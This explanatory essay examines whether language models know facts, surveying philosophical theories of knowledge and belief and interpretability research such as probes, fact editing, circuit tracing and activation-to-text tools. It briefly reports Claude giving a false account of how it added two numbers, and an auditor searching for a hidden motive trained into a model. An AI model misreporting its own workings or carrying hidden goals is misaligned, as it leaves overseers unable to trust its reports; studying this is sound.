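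The requirements for knowing a fact depend on what an intellectual virtue is. Ernest Sosa and John Greco treat it as an ability, such as good eyesight or a good memory, so the model must answer "Paris" because it can recall capitals. Researchers can test for this. Fierro and colleagues describe a study by Biran and others that discarded every fact a model could still predict when crucial parts of the question were missing. A model that answers "Paris" without being told which country the question is about may just have a habit of saying "Paris", whereas one that answers "Paris" for France, "Rome" for Italy and "Nairobi" for Kenya is using an ability to recall capitals.

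For Zagzebski, a virtue is more like a trait of character, and it includes a desire for the truth. Fierro and colleagues turn this into the condition that the cause of the model's belief is "motivated only by truthfulness". This is very strict, since it would exclude a pupil who learned the capitals of Europe to pass a test. Even a looser version is a problem for models, because it is unclear whether training that sometimes rewards accuracy gives a system any motives at all. This is the only theory considered so far on which indifference to truth, the charge in Bergstrom and West's title, would by itself be a reason to deny knowledge.

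Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowledge can't be analysed into belief plus other conditions, and that knowing is itself a mental state. He instead explains belief in terms of knowledge. Roughly, to believe that a tree is a sequoia is to treat it as if one knew that it was. Knowledge also explains behaviour that true belief doesn't. In one of Williamson's examples, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had only a true belief that it was there, he might have found misleading evidence and given up.

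Williamson's view doesn't rule out knowledge in models, but it gives no checklist for establishing it. Someone who follows him would have to ask whether a model has mental states, and whether "it knows that Paris is the capital of France" explains its behaviour better than "it tends to say so". The burglar example suggests that a model that knew this should keep answering "Paris" when a user insists that the capital is Lyon, and should use the fact when it plans a trip or corrects an essay.

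### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues turned five definitions of knowledge into conditions that researchers could test on language models. Three are versions of justified true belief, virtue epistemology and Williamson's view. The fourth comes from Crispin Sartwell, who equates knowledge with true belief but sets a high standard for belief. As Fierro and colleagues interpret Sartwell, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France only if it also believes everything that follows logically from this and nothing that conflicts with it. The fifth is J. L. Austin's more practical definition, under which a model knows the fact if its belief is true and probably leads it to other correct and relevant answers, such as which city a foreign ambassador to France works in.

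To compare the definitions, they questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. So on Sartwell's definition, it didn't know that platypuses are mammals. It did know this on the definition that requires justification, because it could explain step by step that platypuses, though unusual, have the features of mammals. It also knew on Austin's definition, since assuming that mammals don't lay eggs leads to the right answer nearly every time.

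People don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Many who know that the platypus is a mammal that lays eggs would still answer "no" to "Do mammals lay eggs?", and people who believe the axioms of arithmetic don't believe every theorem. If knowing a fact required believing everything that follows from it, people would know very little. A model that fails this test may therefore still know as much as we do.

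Their version of Williamson's view has a different fault. It counts a model as knowing something if it is in the model's "knowledge bank", which on an extreme reading contains whatever the model outputs. Williamson claims that knowledge has no definition, so their version replaces his theory with a claim about storage.

Fierro and colleagues then surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 considered themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Virtue epistemology was the most popular definition among the philosophers, and 62% of them agreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists. Justified true belief had the support of 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. The groups split over plain true belief, which 49% of philosophers rejected and 52% of computer scientists accepted. The knowledge bank was unpopular with both groups, and 84% of philosophers rejected it, but for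 the reason just given, this doesn't show that they reject Williamson's view.

The answers about models were as follows:

| Question | Group | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know now? | Philosophers | 11% | 54% |
| | Computer scientists | 34% | 31% |
| Could they know in theory? | Philosophers | 24% | 33% |
| | Computer scientists | 55% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided or found the question unclear. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, so most of the philosophers who said "no" about current models can't have believed that only humans can know things.

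This survey gives only limited support for telling pupils that models don't know things. Philosophers are the experts on knowledge, and five times as many of them said "no" as "yes", but the 11% who said "yes" were about six people. The philosophers also generally reported understanding language models less well than the computer scientists did, and everyone was answering about the models of 2024. Someone could also answer "no" to mean that models lack real, human-like knowledge, which is the weak form of the claim. The survey does rule out presenting the strong form as settled expert opinion, because even in 2024 more than a third of the philosophers didn't say "no".

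### Does a model believe that Paris is the capital?

Most of these theories say that knowing a fact requires believing it, so we can't use them to decide whether a model knows anything until we know whether it believes anything. Philosophers have three main accounts of what a belief is.

On the representational account, believing that Paris is the capital of France means having an internal state that represents this and plays the right part in reasoning and action. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) gathers five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. A model's internal state would have to carry information about the capital of France, and changing that state would have to change what the model does. The state should also support ordinary reasoning, so that combining it with "the Louvre is in Paris" leads to "the Louvre is in the capital of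 France". The model's states should be structured like the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Finally, the state should exist because some process like evolution selected it for the information it carries. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions, citing experiments on the models' internal workings.

They don't conclude that models have beliefs. A belief also has to combine with desires to produce action, so they ask whether a chatbot has stable dispositions to act, that is, whether its outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They think the behaviour of models in games suggests this but doesn't settle it. It is hard to believe that a system has plans if a small change in wording gives it different ones. They also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that our concepts were made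 for other kinds of mind and that there is no fact of the matter about how those concepts apply to models.

Their caution about action matters less for the belief that Paris is the capital of France than for beliefs in general. A model's answer about the French capital hardly varies with the wording of the question, and a chatbot with tools can act on it, for example by searching for trains to Paris when a user asks for a trip to the capital. But if having any belief requires having desires, a stable answer isn't enough to show that the model has this one.

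On the dispositional account, a belief is a set of tendencies, regardless of the internal workings behind them. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France will say so if asked, correct a friend who says it is Lyon, go to Paris if they need the French parliament, and feel surprised by a map that marks a different city. A chatbot has most of the tendencies that involve language but, as far as anyone can tell, none that involve feeling. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends an account of this kind, allows for in-between cases, in which someone has many of the tendencies but lacks many others, so that neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" is quite right. A chatbot seems to be a case of this kind.

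On the interpretive account, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs predicts its behaviour well enough. Daniel Dennett is its best-known defender. Of the three accounts, this is the easiest for a model to satisfy and the easiest to test without examining the model's internals.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models have degrees of belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked 16 questions about a single unknown, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. Some required a probability and others a decision. If a model has a degree of belief about the unknown, one number should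 account for all 16 answers.

They wrote many of the questions so that the same belief should lead to the same decision. Suppose that a bet pays $r$ points if an event happens and costs one point if it doesn't. For someone who gives the event a probability of $p$ and cares only about the average number of points, the bet is worth taking when

$$pr - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

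With $r = 2$, the threshold is one third. The model should make the same choice whether the instruction is to act whenever the probability is above a third or to treat missing a real case as twice as bad as raising a false alarm.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder estimated the model's degree of belief from its answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weak models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The weaker models also tended to act only at a higher probability when the question was posed as a bet, an inconsistency that had largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. For the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power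 of the full estimate.

This is good evidence that capable models have beliefs in the interpretive sense, at least about questions like these, but weaker evidence that they have beliefs in any stronger sense. A hospital's risk formula could also turn a patient's record into one number and apply any threshold to it, and nobody would say the formula believes the patient is ill. Unlike the models, though, the formula can't also play Werewolf, and Smolin and Wilder could predict the best models' decisions in one area with a rule fitted on the other two. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything.

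They also had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so some beliefs may belong to one conversation with a model and not to the model as a whole. The belief that Paris is the capital of France presumably belongs to the whole model, since it is the same in every conversation.

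Cappelen and Dever would say that nobody needs such experiments. As Millière and Buckner summarise their argument, we reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and we recognise it in ChatGPT the same way we do in a person. Answering a question makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that ChatGPT answered, we are justified in saying that it has them. Cappelen and Dever deny that people who talk like this are speaking loosely or pretending. They also point out that mistakes don't show that a mind is absent, since children make things up and refuse to defend what they say, and no one doubts that children have beliefs.

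If answering requires beliefs, as this argument assumes, a sceptic who is sure that ChatGPT has none can equally conclude that it only seems to answer. We learned to recognise answers among people, all of whom have beliefs, so our skill at recognising them is a poor guide to whether something very different has beliefs too. Still, Cappelen and Dever shift the burden of proof a little, because the sceptic now has to explain what is missing from an exchange that looks like a question and an answer in every observable way.

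Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, urged much more caution in *Talking about Large Language Models*. He doesn't mind people saying that their phone thinks they are in the car park, because nobody is misled. But people can be misled when they say that a language model "knows" or "believes" something, because the words fit so well. He would say that knowing which words are likely to follow "The capital of France is" isn't the same as knowing the capital of France. He also thinks that having beliefs about the world requires being able to revise them in light of evidence from the world, which a model can't do on its own.

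Shanahan is right that the two kinds of knowing are different, but it doesn't follow that a model has only the first, because the way it predicts the words might depend on a representation of the fact. His point about evidence is stronger, since a model's weights stay the same whatever its users tell it. But Shanahan himself distinguishes the bare model from larger systems built around it, and a chatbot that can search the web can find a report that contradicts its first answer and change what it says. This is a limited kind of revision, because the change usually lasts only for that conversation.

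### Kinds of knowledge without full belief

Some philosophers avoid the dispute about belief by describing a kind of knowledge that doesn't require belief. English speakers say "a big red bus", not "a red big bus", though few could state the rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky called this tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge of facts as well as grammar.

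The argument relies on an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies gave in 1990. On this account, tacitly knowing a rule takes more than behaving in accordance with it, but doesn't require having it written down, as an old-fashioned expert system does. For example, two small networks might both complete sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". One has memorised each sentence separately. The other has one internal mechanism that handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another that handles every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. The two networks could give identical answers, but only the one with shared mechanisms has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is. Researchers can tell them apart by intervening, because changing a shared mechanism changes all the answers about the tower, while changing one memorised pair changes only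 one answer.

Davies also required that the inputs and outputs be about something, and that inputs with similar meanings share a property that sends them to the same mechanism. He thought neural networks would fail the second requirement because their pattern for a word varies with its context, which leaves nothing identical to trigger the mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical. Language models place words with similar meanings close together, and this closeness may be enough to send them to the same mechanism.

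By Budding's standard, a model knows that Paris is the capital of France if one mechanism is responsible for its answers to "What is France's capital?", "Which city is the seat of the French government?" and so on. As evidence that real models work this way, Budding cites experiments by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model then also gave the new location in answer to differently worded questions. Budding considers this evidence convincing but preliminary.

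It is controversial whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge, and Budding leaves the question open. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France normally involves having the concept of a capital, and a person can use that knowledge for almost anything, from crosswords to diplomacy. Tacit knowledge of grammar helps them only to produce and understand sentences. Chatbots seem closer to the person who knows about Paris, because the same fact turns up when they write quizzes, plan holidays and mark essays.

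In a 2024 article on what language models know, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim make a different distinction, between instrumental and worldly knowledge. They say a model has instrumental knowledge because it can use next-token generation to succeed at tasks. People have worldly knowledge when they grasp the things and processes that words describe, and a language model might acquire some if solving its tasks leads it to build a model of the world. On this account, a model that answers "Paris" has at least instrumental knowledge, but how much worldly knowledge it has is an open question.

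Paul and Yildirim's distinction would let a teacher say that models don't know things as we do without saying that they know nothing. Krzanowski and Lipińska want to make a stronger claim with their term "knowledgeS", which refers to the structured information in a model. They describe it as "not lesser, just different" from human knowledge, but also call it simulated. They admit that they can't tell whether it is a new kind of knowledge or a false impression of meaning, so the term mostly labels an open question.

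### The case that models know nothing at all

Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply to Yildirim and Paul in *LLMs don't know anything*. They compare a language model to a map, which "does not know the way home", and to an abacus, which isn't clever at arithmetic. A map isn't ignorant either. It is a tool, and the people who make and use it have the knowledge. A language model likewise performs our tasks and has none of its own, so they conclude that it isn't an agent and is in no position to know anything.

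Goddu and colleagues also object to the word "instrumental". In research on animals, instrumental learning means finding out what one's own actions bring about, as a rat does when it presses a lever and gets food. They think that people learn about causes by acting, and that watching and predicting can never replace this. For example, someone who watches coloured lights on a wall cycle through green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without knowing that the lights come from a traffic signal outside the window, or that switching off the signal would stop them.

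The traffic light example shows that someone can predict well and understand little. But the argument is about causes, and "Paris is the capital of France" isn't a causal claim. A child can know it without knowing how a city becomes a capital or what would make the capital change. So models could still know facts of this kind even if they have no causal understanding, though that would be a serious gap. The argument also doesn't cover training by reward, which is at least a little like the rat and its lever.

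The comparison with a map is more challenging, because a map contains a lot of information about France and clearly knows none of it. A good sheepdog knows where the sheep are even though farmers breed and train it to do a job, so serving somebody else's purposes can't be why the map knows nothing. The relevant difference is that the dog uses its information to do things, and a chatbot is somewhere between the two. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Patrick Butlin that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps, which many systems built on language models arguably do. But they judge that such systems are still more like passive tools than self-starting actors. Goddu and colleagues would presumably add that a dog is alive and has something at stake.

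Their position is coherent, and it is the most direct philosophical support for the strong form. It depends on the premise that only agents of a fairly rich kind can know anything, which has nothing to do with patterns or next-token prediction. How far the other theories permit the strong form depends largely on the account of belief that goes with them:

| Theory | What a model needs in order to know that Paris is the capital | Does the theory permit the strong no-knowledge claim? |
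|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | A belief that fits with its other beliefs | Only if models have no beliefs, or none coherent enough |
| True belief that leads to other right answers (Austin) | A belief that helps it answer related questions | Only if models have no beliefs |
| Justified true belief | A belief with good grounds | Yes, if models have no beliefs or if the grounds must be reasons they grasp; otherwise no |
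| Reliabilism | A belief from a process that is usually right | Only if models have no beliefs |
| Virtue as ability (Sosa, Greco) | A belief that is true because of its ability to recall such facts | Only if models have no beliefs |
| Virtue as character (Zagzebski) | A belief that comes from a desire for truth | Yes, unless training can produce such a desire |
| Knowledge without analysis (Williamson) | The mental state of knowing | Yes, if models have no mental states; otherwise it is open |
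| Tacit knowledge (Davies, Budding) | One internal mechanism behind its various answers about the fact | No, provided that tacit knowledge counts as knowledge |
| Instrumental knowledge (Yildirim and Paul) | Success at tasks through next-token generation | No |
| Knowledge for agents only (Goddu and colleagues) | Aims and actions of its own | Yes |

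## What do researchers find when they look for facts inside a model?

On several theories, whether a model knows that Paris is the capital of France depends on what happens inside it. Researchers can directly test two of Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions for representation. They use probes to check whether a model's activity carries information about something, and interventions to check whether the model uses that information.

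### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. This list, written as a vector $h$, is the model's activity at that point. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from $h$.

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model's activity carries the information that a city is in Europe. She gives the model the names of several hundred cities, records $h$ at the same layer each time, and labels each city 1 if it is in Europe and 0 if it isn't. Then she fits the formula

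$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is an extra number. The function $\sigma$ turns any score into a value between 0 and 1, so $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the city is in Europe. A program adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the European cities and low for the others. The model's own weights stay the same. Finally, she tests the probe on cities she left out of the fitting.

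Imagine that $h$ has only two numbers and that the fitting gives $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. The results might look like this:

| City | Activity $h$ | Score $w \cdot h + b$ | Probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon (used in fitting) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Osaka (used in fitting) | (0.2, 1.4) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Turin (new) | (1.1, 0.7) | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The probe puts Turin in Europe, although nobody gave it a label for Turin. If it also picks the right continent for most other cities it had no labels for, the model's activity carries information about which continent a city is on.

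One reason to be careful with such a result is that a flexible probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. To test a probe that reads parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. The model's activity can't contain the random labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which. If it does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones shows little about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that this was often true of probes that were small neural networks, and much less true of linear probes like the one above.

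The other worry is that the information is there but the model never uses it. An intervention can rule this out, though a control task can't. In the example, the researcher could subtract $0.4w$ from Turin's activity, which changes it from (1.1, 0.7) to (0.3, 1.1) and the probe's score from 1.0 to −1.0, and then let the model continue. If it now writes that Turin is in Asia, it was using the information. If it still writes "Europe", either the probe found something that doesn't affect the answer or the researcher changed it in the wrong place.

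Millière and Buckner explain how researchers can combine the two methods to show that a model's internal state is wrong about something. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject. A researcher can use a probe to check whether the model's activity at that point represents the subject as plural and, if it does, shift the activity towards singular. If the model then writes "is", the original mistake probably came from a false internal record of the subject. They also cite Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity and found that the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects.

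### Capitals, board games and maps

The first well-known study of facts in language models tested their answers rather than looking inside them. In 2019, Fabio Petroni and colleagues turned tens of thousands of facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and gave them to BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. On the largest set of facts, BERT's first choice was right 32% of the time. For facts with one answer in each direction, such as a country and its capital, it was right about 75% of the time. Nobody had trained BERT to answer questions. Nina Poerner and colleagues soon pointed out that some answers were guessable, since a person with an Italian-sounding name was probably born in Italy. BERT's score fell when they removed such facts. Guessing from names explains some of the correct birthplaces, but it hardly explains the correct capitals.

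In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked inside a model simple enough to check thoroughly. They trained it to predict moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs by trapping them. The model saw only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, it chose an illegal move about once in 10,000 turns. It hadn't memorised the games. When the researchers removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the model still almost never made an illegal move in games that began that way.

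They then trained probes to read each square of the board as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained model, compared with about 26% on a model with random weights. The researchers also changed the model's internal activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. If the model was using the board, its next moves should now be legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves in its input was the same. Judged against the altered board, its predictions contained 2.68 errors on average before the change and 0.12 after it.

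Li and colleagues' successful probes were small neural networks. Their linear probes mostly failed, and in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why. The model labels discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which makes sense for a system that predicts both players' moves. With those labels, a linear probe was right more than 99% of the time. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even when the model contains the information.

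The Othello model is the best evidence that training on sequences can produce a representation of what the sequences describe, since both conditions hold. But the representation is untidy. Millière and Buckner report later work in which the model seemed to compute the board position with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right answer. There is also no evidence that the model searches through several future moves to find a good one.

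Othello also has a small and perfectly regular world, unlike geography. In the best-known study of ordinary language models, from 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, the names of about 40,000 places and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude. For places the probe hadn't seen, the largest model reached an $R^2$ of about 0.91, where 1 means perfect estimates and 0 means estimates no better than always guessing the average. When plotted, the estimates form a recognisable map of the world, though the map was much worse for places within New York City. Probes could also read when historical figures had died and when songs, films and books had come out.

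This shows that the model's activity carries a lot of geographical information. The information is more than a list of separate facts, because places close together on Earth tend to be close together along the probe's directions. It is weaker evidence that the model uses this map. Texts mention neighbouring places together, so the map could be a by-product of learning which names occur in similar contexts. Also, most of the study involved reading the information rather than changing it.

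### Editing a stored fact

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues had already tried to change individual facts in a model, in the Eiffel Tower experiments that Budding uses as evidence for tacit knowledge. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores a fact. They gave it a sentence like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activity as it predicted "Seattle". Then they ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. In further runs they kept the noise but restored the original activity at one place at a time. If restoring one place made "Seattle" likely again, that place was carrying the fact. Across about a thousand facts, the most important places were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

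In those layers, Meng and colleagues treated a table of weights $W$ as a kind of lookup. It receives a vector $k$, which stands for the subject, and produces a vector $v = Wk$, which carries facts about the subject. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they needed new weights that turn the tower's $k$ into a different vector $v^*$, one that makes the model answer "Rome". The simplest change that does this is

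$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Adding $\Delta W$ to $W$ makes the layer output exactly $v^*$ for the tower and changes nothing for any subject whose vector is at right angles to $k$. The vectors for real subjects overlap, so the researchers' method also accounts for the vectors the layer usually receives, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

After researchers edited a fact in GPT-2 XL, the model always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It also did so for 96% of rewordings, so the edit had changed more than the response to one sentence. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the correct answer 75% of the time, down from 78% before the edit.

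Later studies cast doubt on both parts of this work. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the places where restoring activity had the largest effect were not the best places to edit. They could often change a fact just as well in a different layer, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. An edit can also override the old fact without replacing it, much as a note on an office door can redirect visitors without changing the building's directory.

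The same year, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. If someone edits a model so that a man has a new son, the son should also gain the man's other children as siblings. On a set of 5,000 edits, the editing methods of the time often failed to produce such changes. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also stop recommending it to tourists in Paris. The failures may be due to the editing methods rather than the models, because ordinary training presents a fact along with thousands of related sentences, which an edit leaves out. Either way, editing experiments give good evidence that different wordings of a fact share a mechanism, but not that the fact is connected to everything it implies.

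### Following a fact through the model

A fact is more like knowledge if a model can use it to work out something else than if the model can only repeat it. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Reaching the right answer, Austin, takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have gone straight from Dallas to Austin if its training text often mentioned Dallas, Austin and capitals together.

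To find out, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's layers using millions of parts called features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the idea of a capital. They then traced how these features influenced one another for this one sentence. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" likely. The model used this inference alongside a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

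The intervention by Lindsey and colleagues is the convincing evidence. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When they used activity for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople". The sentence still mentioned Dallas, so an association between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain these answers. The model was combining a stored fact about a city with a stored fact about a state. This is hard to reconcile with Bergstrom and West's claim that language models have "no underlying factual model", at least if they mean that nothing inside the models stores facts separately from particular sentences.

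The same study traced how the model added 36 and 59. One route estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. That account was false, which is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's description of its own workings. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in lists of academic references, where predicting a year took the same addition, so the mechanism isn't just a memory of worked examples.

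Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the sentences they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Their second network is also an imperfect copy of the original, and every trace leaves out some of the computation. The researchers confirmed the Dallas result by intervening on the original model, so it is strong evidence about that one inference, but these limits make it weaker evidence about how models answer factual questions in general.

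Anthropic's more recent work suggests that the Dallas example reflects a broader pattern. Its researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many positions in text. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, the lens revealed a small "workspace" of concepts that models can put into words and that play a causal role in multi-step reasoning. Other processing in the model is more automatic.

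Some positions add mostly noise to the average. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* a version of the lens that sorts the activity at each layer into clusters, fits a separate table to each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They ask readers to treat this as preliminary work, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

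Stored facts can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe research on syllogisms, arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Models can form a mechanism for these that works whatever A, B and C are, but stored information about the world can override it when a valid conclusion is false. People make the same mistake. The models' errors show that the stored information affects their output.

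### Translating activity into text

All these methods require a researcher to decide what to look for or to interpret a complicated diagram. In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool that describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives a vector of activity $h$ and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and has to reconstruct the vector. If the reconstruction, $\hat h$, is close to $h$, the description must have contained much of the information in it. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, and the score is

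$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activity. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a few paragraphs of text captured most of the variation in the activity but lost at least a fifth of it.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, a text description of its internal activity already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activity and shifted the model's activity in the direction of the difference between them. The model stopped ending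 the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The tool has also led researchers to evidence they could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They eventually found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

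The descriptions can be false, because they are scored only on how useful they are for reconstructing the activity. The tool described one text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't there, and in other cases it might name a particular king when the text had mentioned only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The copy that writes the descriptions is also a language model with its own store of facts, so if it describes Paris as the capital of France, the fact might have come from the activity or from the copy's own weights. Only an intervention can show which.

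Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for a general audience, describes a model's internal activity as encoding "Claude's thoughts", which assumes that Claude has thoughts, though the experiments don't settle that question. The paper is more careful about its tool's reliability. Researchers gave the tool to an automated auditor to find a hidden motive that they had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The tool also takes a lot of computation, since it writes hundreds of tokens for every vector it reads.

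Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities, as Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The team used to aim for a full explanation of neural networks, by breaking models into understandable components and describing how they work together. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey thinks it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor a model's activity directly. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so what a model writes is becoming a less reliable guide to how it reached its answer.

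Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Other researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses his team examined in Qwen3-32B have one main job. One neuron, for instance, responds to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on how broadly one defines "one job". Researchers can now find and change many particular facts in a model, but nobody can list everything it has stored or explain most of what it does.

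### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

The strongest evidence against reading too much into accurate predictions comes from astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to things Kepler's rules don't cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

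Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

To look for gravity inside a model, Vafa and colleagues gave it a little training on a new task and examined how it answered the rest. They didn't use an ordinary probe, pointing out that a probe may be able to read many different things from the same activity and can't show which of them the model relies on. A system that had learned Newton's mechanics should treat two planets alike if they have the same masses, relative positions and velocities. Across 100 small training sets, the model often gave similar answers for planets in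 very different situations and different answers for planets in very similar ones.

They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. For one sample of solar systems it found that the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which is nonsense and doesn't even include the distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all of them wrong. When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

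They found something similar in Othello. Models that almost always predicted a legal move didn't rely consistently on the board when they learned new tasks. The models tended to treat two different boards as the same if the same moves were legal on both. Predicting legal moves requires only that information, so the result supports the suspicion that training on prediction teaches a model only as much about the world as its predictions require. But in the same paper, a model that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time at deciding which player had more discs on the board, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of model without that training. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught it a lot about boards, as Li and Nanda would expect.

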